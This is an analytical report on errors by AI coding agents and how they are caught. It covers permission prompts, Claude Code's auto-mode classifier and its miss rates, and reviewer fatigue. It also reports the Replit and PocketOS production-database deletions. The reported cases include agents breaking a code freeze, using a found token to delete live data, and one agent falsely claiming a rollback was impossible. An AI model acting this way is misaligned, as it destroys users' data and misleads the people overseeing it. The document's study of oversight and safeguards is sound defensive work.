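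The classification of these 56 cases is also a judgment, since some restored agents might have chosen differently the second time. A harness can keep the agent from restarting with the same assumptions by adding what the failed attempt revealed, such as "changing this file did not change the invoice". If the task description was garbled, the harness has to go back to the user's original request, because every checkpoint taken after the handover contains the garbled version.

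We can learn almost nothing from the sample about actions with outside effects, which rolling back the agent's state can't undo. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed environments, and none of the 95 runs changed a shared or third-party system.

### Recovery methods that researchers have tried

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its ordinary applications. Returning them to an ideal earlier state improved their results more than resetting the environment did. The right rollback therefore helps, but the experimenters supplied the right state, and in real use an agent would have to find it.

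The largest gain comes from choosing among finished runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. For each task, they took several complete runs by other agents and kept the one Scout rated highest.

| Benchmark | One run | Best run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
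| BixBench (scientific data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the gain there is seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3% when it chose from the same runs. Scout makes retries more useful by picking the better result, but it doesn't repair anything. The developer has to pay for several complete runs, each in its own copy of the environment. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such a model could also stop an agent at its first mistake, but they haven't tested this.

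Li and Cai trained agents to recover within a run. Their harness restored a saved state from a failed run, inserted a hint from a stronger model about what to reconsider, and let the agent continue. The agent then learned from these continuations with the hints removed. Qwen3-8B's score on two benchmarks rose from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after standard reinforcement learning. However, the share of runs in which it corrected all its errors was only 2.7 points higher than with the standard method. The trained agent also made fewer errors, so better recovery probably explains only part of the gain.

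A recovery step can also ruin a run that was going well. In one set of 106 tasks, Xiao and colleagues had the harness look at the room again immediately after an observation. When the observation was out of date, looking again rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10. When the observation was correct, looking again rescued 2 and spoiled 6. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the run so far, whether looking again would help. Across 300 new runs, a quarter of them with correct observations, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 runs rescued and 2 spoiled. The model never intervened when the observations were correct. A plain error detector that intervened about as often reached 72.3%, too small a difference to show which method is better, so most of the benefit may come from not intervening in runs that are going well.

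## Permission prompts in coding agents: what human review catches

To recover from an error, an agent has to find and undo it, whereas a check before the action only has to stop it. Many coding agents therefore ask for permission. The harness shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. In THERP's terms, the user is a second person asked to check one thing at a time. How much risk this removes depends on how often users notice a bad action, which researchers measured in several experiments in 2026.

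### How Claude Code asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In the invoice job, the agent could read the code freely but would ask before changing the price file or running the tests.

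For a file edit, many agents show the user a diff, which marks the lines that would change. For a command, most show only the command on a single line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out in a review of approval designs.

Claude Code's users can get rid of most prompts in several ways:

- answer a prompt with "don't ask again"
- write an allow rule for a kind of command, such as any Python script
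- let the agent edit files in the project freely, while it still asks about most other commands
- bypass nearly all prompts
- choose auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user

Many users were skipping permission prompts by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, and that 62% of all users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

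There is also a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

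Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a turn without prompts may run longer and give the user more time to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading of the same data, in which experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

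The agent stops by itself too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A model sorted the reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
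| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops are about what the user wants or knows, which a request for permission to run a command hardly covers. The figures date from before auto mode became the default. Claude may now stop less often, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

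### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Such high approval rates mean either that the agent rarely proposes anything bad or that users have stopped reading the prompts.

Let h be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions that users reject, and f the share of harmless actions that they reject anyway, perhaps because they would do the job differently. Then

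Approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer rejects 2% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful action approves about 97% of prompts, and one who catches none approves about 98%. The approval rate therefore barely depends on c, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, which matters most for safety.

Anthropic suspects that many users click through permission prompts reflexively, and points out that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they find errors in them, since a user may reject a sound plan because another design is better.

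For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how carefully people review requests, so they don't settle the question either.

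A developer could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved actions, but if one in a thousand is harmful, the experts would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting harmful actions is much more efficient, because the experimenter knows which actions are harmful and can measure c directly.

### Three experiments with planted errors

In the largest of these tests, which Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

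The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects may do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. But the gap is far too large for modest differences in motivation to close.

Testers also added little to the classifier, catching six (5%) of the 116 commands it let through. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the share would have risen to 90.5%.

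In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished code. Each of 36 participants used an agent to write six Python functions. Two contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks provided. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

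One function had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect:

| Stage of the review | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
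| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.) The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Most people checked something, but many didn't think of what could be wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of the seven. Most of them allowed one of these, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome.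 Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the other six.

| Experiment | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in a third of tasks, obvious ones in another third | 39% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

People caught a larger share of errors when errors were more common. The experiments differ in other ways, so rarity can't explain the whole pattern. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while Anthropic's testers had to judge commands.

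### When errors are rare

Human-factors researchers described this problem long before coding agents existed. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to supervise a process while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely. They also found automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence.

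Like THERP's checkers, reviewers may become less attentive as an agent becomes more reliable. If the agent's error rate halves but the reviewer's miss rate rises from 50% to 100%, the same number of errors get through.

Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. The gap can be much longer in ordinary work, where hundreds of correct actions can separate two errors.

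### The reviewer as a THERP checker

A permission prompt stops a harmful action only if it appears and the user recognises the danger and refuses. If prompts appear in 75% of sessions and users then catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the recovery probability is 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%. This estimate is rough because harmful actions may not be spread evenly across sessions. By comparison, the second operator in THERP, sent to check one switch, misses a wrong setting only 5% of the time.

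Workload is one reason for the difference. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (Part of the drop may be because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group.) *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that prompts about routine actions use up attention that reviewers need for the dangerous action. A reviewer who sees five requests may be safer than one who sees three hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers could deliberately wear reviewers out.

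Yan's experiment gives the argument only limited support. In one group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, but participants still blocked those seven actions only 54% of the time. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing them might still help in longer sessions.

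The miss rate also depends on what the prompt shows. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which even a well-rested reviewer can't see from the command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision.

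A reviewer does worst when the agent's own summary is the only evidence. If the agent edits the wrong file without detecting the mistake, reading the summary more carefully doesn't help, so the reviewer's errors depend almost entirely on the agent's. Some participants in the programming study created this dependence themselves by asking the agent that wrote the code to check it.

### The classifier that replaces most prompts

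Auto mode avoids this dependence by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or its tool results. Otherwise the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, or hostile text on a web page could mislead it. When Anthropic gave the classifier the hidden text, it performed worse on the company's test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

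An action in Claude Code passes through up to three filters. The first immediately allows tools that only read, and the second allows edits to files inside the project. Everything else goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast first stage either allows or blocks the action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier detected that Claude had chosen a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

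In Anthropic's published tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is about 9% to 30%.

The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The last row comes from a much harder test.

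| Check | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, at the testers' average | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not measured |
| Fast first stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 84 |
| Full classifier | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Full classifier, ambiguous requests | 1.9 | 8.1 | 196 |

With the full classifier, about two thirds of the 12 blocked actions are harmful. The classifier stops 83% of harmful actions, but if its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 harmful actions gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%.

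The second stage removes 80 false alarms but misses one more harmful action. A developer could instead have a person review everything the first stage flags, about 94 actions. To match the second stage, that person would need to catch 89% of the harmful ones, far more than people caught in any of the three experiments.

One harmful action in a hundred is probably too high an estimate for ordinary work. If the rate were one in 10,000, the classifier would wrongly block 40 harmless actions for every harmful action it checked, and only about one block in 49 would be correct. People who saw these alarms would soon learn to ignore them. Auto mode instead sends a blocked action back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. It brings the user back in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

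The last row of the table comes from AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling a job or cleaning up old files, many with deliberately vague requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have stopped. The published rates imply that an earlier filter let 51 of these through without sending them to the classifier, and that the classifier checked and allowed the other 64. In THERP's terms, nearly half of the failures were failures to carry out the check.

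The classifier's hardest cases are especially common in these tasks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. One vague request can cause the classifier to misjudge several actions, so its misses probably come in clusters.

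The user can help by saying what the agent may touch. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this on the checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found that it improved permission checking. The Codex checker has another advantage on such tasks because it reads part of the tools' output and can look things up. It can find out whose job the agent is about to cancel, while Claude Code's classifier has to judge from the request and the command.

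Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps picking manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

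### Approving, reviewing or watching

Approving each action can stop harm before it happens, which later review can't do. The user also knows what the request meant, and misjudging that is the classifier's most common failure. Some of the 52 overeager actions are on record only because an employee refused them. Reading every prompt carefully is hard when there are hundreds, but Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who does, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

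Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds. If the plan for the invoice job names the abandoned price file, a developer who knows the shop's code can correct it in seconds, but might approve the edit itself because a diff of the wrong file can look sensible. Plans also suit what people are good at. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while the AI reviewers commented far more on formatting. Three AI reviewers reproduced at most 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This comparison covers only what people noticed, so it can't show what they overlooked.

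But an approved plan doesn't determine which commands the agent will run, and one of Claude Code's approval options switches straight to auto mode, so someone also has to review the result. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a shift towards evidence that the agent supplies, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps to reproduce a fault. This is better than a summary if the reviewer asks what the tests leave out. Practice seems to help. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done.

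Watching a run takes the least effort per action. It also lets the user provide knowledge that the agent lacks, which is the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code. Anthropic argues that oversight is effective if a person can intervene when it matters, without approving every action. To intervene, the person must be watching, but one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees watched YouTube while the agent worked. The agent must also stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop.

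Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A user can combine the three kinds of review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a harness could recognise those reliably, it could prompt the user only for them, about 8 actions in 1,000, which is few enough for a person to read each one. The classifier and a review of the result could cover the other 992, because mistakes among them can still be undone.

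## A deleted production database: errors that cannot be undone

A harness can require approval for irreversible actions only if it can detect them, and a command that is harmless on test data can be disastrous on live data. Replit runs a service that builds and hosts apps from written requests. In July 2025, its agent deleted the records in a customer's live database, although the customer had forbidden any changes.

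### What happened at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts and had declared a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent's standing instructions read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin also says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

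The agent's own messages, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes from Lemkin's screenshots, give this sequence:

1. The agent queried the database and it appeared empty.
2. Without asking, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that updates a database's structure. It took the command to be safe because Drizzle, the tool involved, had reported "No changes detected".
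3. Lemkin told it to stop, but too late.
4. The agent reported that it had destroyed all the live data, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent's account doesn't explain the deletion. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the data was gone before the command ran, and a tool that finds nothing to change shouldn't delete anything. An earlier action may have removed the records, or the agent's account may be wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV.

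The agent wrote its explanation in reply to accusing questions, so it is poor evidence of the cause. It said it had "panicked" and destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using it for nine days. It also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. As The Stack points out, Replit had documented that a rollback included database changes, and when Lemkin tried one, it worked. Masad's explanation, in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), was that the agent had no access to the right internal documents.

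Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin, while Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be describing Lemkin's use of Replit's rollback feature. Some reports also connect the deletion with 4,000 fictional people the agent invented, but The Register lists inventing them as a separate error.

The freeze was only a written instruction, and according to SaaStr's own account, Replit had no way to enforce one. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds of Lemkin complaining about the problem. Unknown to Lemkin, Replit also kept test data and live customer data in a single database. Replit acknowledged the shared database in its announcement of the new arrangement, quoted by PulseAugur.

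Replit then gave apps separate development and production databases, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and added a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr objected that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. The separate databases are the stronger measure because, according to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval.

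### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because the customer, PocketOS, and the hosting company, Railway, both published detailed accounts and agree on which command did the damage. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.

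The agent looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single call that took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and Crane's own backups, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

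The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two had been in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

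Abdelwahab describes the incident for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that the API deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting them. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

Crane says every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make this option obvious. When other people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In practice there is little difference between giving an agent access and leaving a credential where it can find it, because an agent that can read files and run commands has the permissions of every credential it can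 find.

### The event tree

In both cases, several things had to go wrong in a row. THERP's event tree has a fork for each one, and the path to permanent loss follows the failure branch at every fork.

| Fork | Replit | PocketOS | What could end the path here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | The command is safe | Deleting the volume affects only staging | A check of what the command will affect |
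| Credentials within reach | Direct access to live data | Account-wide token in a file | Narrower permissions |
| Test and live systems not separated | One database for both | One token for every environment | Separate databases and tokens |
| No confirmation | The freeze was only an instruction | The API deleted immediately | Approval that the service enforces |
| No independent backup | A backup existed, but the agent denied it | Railway had one at another site | A copy that the agent can't delete |

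Neither deletion was permanent, because a usable copy of the data existed in both cases, but nobody could undo the disruption at the rental counters that Saturday.

A check could have prevented the deletion by correcting the agent's belief that the volume was for staging, or by requiring confirmation. Looking up which service used the volume would have shown that it was live. A request for confirmation is less certain to work, because an agent with that belief will tell the user it is deleting a staging volume, and the user may well agree. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. But his suggestion of typing the volume's name wouldn't meet that standard, because an agent can type a name.

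Fixing the credentials, the separation and the backup requires changes to permissions or to the system. Unlike checks, these changes don't depend on what anyone believes. If the token had worked only for staging, the call would have returned an error, however sure the agent was.

These safeguards may still fail together, because a company that leaves broad tokens in its files may also lack good backups. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong thing in one run in 1,000, and each of the four later safeguards is missing at 20% of companies. Permanent loss would occur in one run in 625,000 if the gaps were independent (0.001 × 0.2⁴), but in one in 5,000 if the same 20% of companies lacked all four safeguards.

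The last column does not include written instructions. In both cases the agent had rules against what it did, and quoted them afterwards. Instructions probably prevent some deletions, but they depend on the same model whose errors they are meant to stop.

### Equal success rates, unequal losses

A success rate counts a deleted database as one failed run, the same as a misspelt heading. The expected loss takes the damage into account:

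Expected loss per run = Σ eᵢ(1 − rᵢ)Lᵢ

Here eᵢ is the expected number of errors of kind i in a run, rᵢ is the probability of recovering from one, and Lᵢ is the loss from one if there is no recovery.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 jobs of 100 steps each, and one step in each job touches live data. The agent makes a single error in 500 of the jobs, and each error spoils its job. Two of the errors delete live data and cost $100,000 each, and the other 498 cost $20 each in rework. A second agent uses the same model and makes the same errors, but it doesn't have permission to delete live data, so its two attempts to delete it cost only rework.

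| | With live access | Without live access |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Success rate per job | 95% | 95% |
| Loss from ordinary errors | $9,960 | $10,000 |
| Loss from deletions | $200,000 | $0 |
| Average loss per job | $21 | $1 |

The agent with live access makes errors at 0.02% of the steps that involve live data, a lower rate than at its other steps, but these errors cause 95% of its losses. A better agent that succeeded at 98% of jobs but also deleted live data twice would lose about $20 per job. Halving the ordinary errors would save 50 cents per job, while a delay that let someone reverse nine in ten deletions would save $18.

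Testing is also unlikely to reveal the difference. At two deletions in 10,000 jobs, a test of 500 jobs would contain no deletions about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 15,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing one. It is much quicker to list the credentials the agent can reach and ask what it could destroy with each one.

### What a rollback can't reach

A rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a rollback returns the project's files, the conversation and the agent's memory to an earlier state. It restores the development database only if the user selects it, and the production database needs a separate restore. A host can include an outside system in the checkpoint if it also controls that system. Neon, a database company, describes how Replit restores code and data together by switching to a saved branch of the database.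 A host does not control a customer's inbox or bank account, so no checkpoint can include them.

Restoring one system can also make its data inconsistent with data in other systems. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's newest customers had no accounts in its database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

For an agent, the more dangerous mismatch is between its memory and the outside world. Suppose the agent in the invoice job also refunds customers who paid too much. It sends 40 refunds, then breaks the price file, and the developer restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the refunds. The agent now has no record of them and sends all 40 again. The models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested made a similar mistake after receiving a false message that an action had failed.

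To prevent this, the harness can give each refund an identifier based on the invoice number, and the payment service can refuse to process the same identifier twice. Generating a new identifier for each attempt wouldn't help. The harness should also log outside actions in a place that a rollback can't erase, and show the log to the restored agent before it continues.

Once an action has taken effect outside the system, the only remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. The developer can ask customers to return duplicate refunds, or send a correction after a wrong email. Compensation can fail, since some customers will keep the money, and a correction can't make them forget the original email.

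Delaying the action is better, because cancelling a pending deletion leaves nothing to compensate for. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through its API now also wait 48 hours. That delay would have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help if nobody opened a deleted archive until the following month. Actions that must take effect immediately, such as blocking a stolen card, can't be delayed.

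A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out, so it can reveal a mistaken belief in time to correct it, but only if someone reads the result. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code move a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases. Fortune (2026) reports that, because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly identify what was real and what was safe to delete. Terraform has one command that lists the planned changes and another that carries them out. Grigorev says he let the agent run both instead of reviewing the plan himself, in a passage quoted in the discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026). *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, recounts how the agent deleted the live site and its database, which he later restored.

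A dry run can also give false reassurance. If the Replit agent's account is right, it took "No changes detected" as evidence that its command was safe. But that message was about the database's structure, which can be correct even when the database has no records.

### What an incident can establish

Incidents like these become known because they are dramatic, so they don't show how often agents cause such damage. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but nobody posts about the thousands of runs in which an agent left the database alone. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of runs. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million runs, and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion.

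Incident records can also be incomplete. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery, which the AI Incident Database entry includes. Records may instead understate quiet errors, since a case where an agent alters a few prices in a live database may never appear in any collection.

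The objection is right about rates, but a single incident can prove that a failure is possible. Before April 2026, a developer might have thought that a token for managing domains couldn't delete a database, and one case is enough to disprove that. Developers can also use incidents to add branches missing from an event tree built only from their own recorded runs.

Similar deletions elsewhere show that the cause isn't specific to one agent or company. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, so customers had no reason to count on the disaster backups that later restored PocketOS's data. In July 2026, a year after Replit began separating its databases, on a different service, Claude Opus 5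 confused a live database with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

A developer who wants to know how often an agent would delete a volume this way has to measure it. They could recreate the PocketOS situation with a credential that doesn't match, a token in an unrelated file and a disposable volume that looks live, then run the agent through it 1,000 times. If the agent never deleted the volume, the true deletion rate in that situation would probably be below 0.3%. That could still mean up to three deletions in 1,000 runs, so the developer should remove the token anyway.

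## Where to place checks: one agent task worked through

An evaluator can combine error rates, recovery, dependence and losses in a single calculation for the invoice job. The inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- The job takes 200 steps. The agent plans in the first 20, then edits and tests. In the last step it sends corrected invoices to customers, which nobody can undo.
- The agent makes an error at 1% of steps and corrects 80% of its errors itself.
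- The remaining errors are independent and equally likely at every step.
- A faulty release costs $5,000, and redoing a step costs $1.
- An hour of a reviewer's time costs $100.

An uncorrected error therefore arises at 0.2% of steps, and 0.998²⁰⁰ = 67% of runs end without one. With no review, the other 33% lead to faulty releases, at an average loss of $1,650 per job. (About 6% of runs would contain two or more uncorrected errors, but the calculation treats each faulty run as having one.)

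If a reviewer also inspects the finished work just before the release and misses 10% of faulty runs, independently of the agent's errors, 3% of jobs end in a faulty release. Under THERP's high dependence, the same reviewer misses 55% of faulty runs, and 18% of jobs end in a faulty release. To get back to 3% with this reviewer, the agent would have to correct 97% of its errors instead of 80%. Even the 10% miss rate is optimistic, since participants in the programming study failed to fix 61% of silent defects.

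### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the loss it prevents on average, minus what it costs:

Value = P(uncorrected error present) × P(check catches it) × P(response works) × loss avoided − cost of the check

If the reviewer finds an error just before the release, the agent has to redo 100 steps on average, so the loss avoided is $4,900. If the response always works, the review is worth 0.33 × 0.9 × $4,900 − $100, or about $1,355 per job. If the response removed the error only 70% of the time, the value would fall to about $920. False alarms would add about $13 per job to the cost if the reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of sound runs, at $200 each.

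For a second check, the first probability is the chance that an error is still there. Another hour with the same reviewer is worth only about $46 if the misses are independent. If they are highly dependent, it loses $27, because this reviewer will miss most of the remaining errors again. A test invoice that costs $10 and exposes half of the errors the reviewer missed would be worth about $71.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for a chain of agents that pass work to each other. Its version has one more factor, the chance that the next agent doesn't introduce a new error, since a check on incoming work can't catch an error made later. The paper also considers a cheap check that relies on the same tool as the work it inspects. Suppose a test suite costs $5 and catches 60% of errors normally,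 but only 6% when the test environment is broken. In the invoice job, it is worth $965 if the environment works and $92 if it is broken, and the developer may not know which is the case. Anand and Singh find that as a tool fault becomes more likely, the best choice can switch to an independent reviewer, or to no check at all if the reviewer costs too much. They tested this on simulated data, not on working agents.

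### One hour of review in five places

Suppose the developer has one hour of reviewing time per job, and assume that each minute of review catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If a one-hour review misses 10% of errors, a half-hour review misses 32% and a 12-minute review misses 63%. Each review covers all the work so far. A review right after the release can still save half of the $5,000, for example if corrections go out before customers pay.

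| Placement | How the reviewer spends the hour | Faulty releases | Average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 33% | $1,650 |
| Every step | 18 seconds at each step | 13% | $650 |
| Even spacing | 12 minutes every 40 steps, the last just before the release | 10% | $519 |
| After the plan | 60 minutes after step 20 | 30% | $1,502 |
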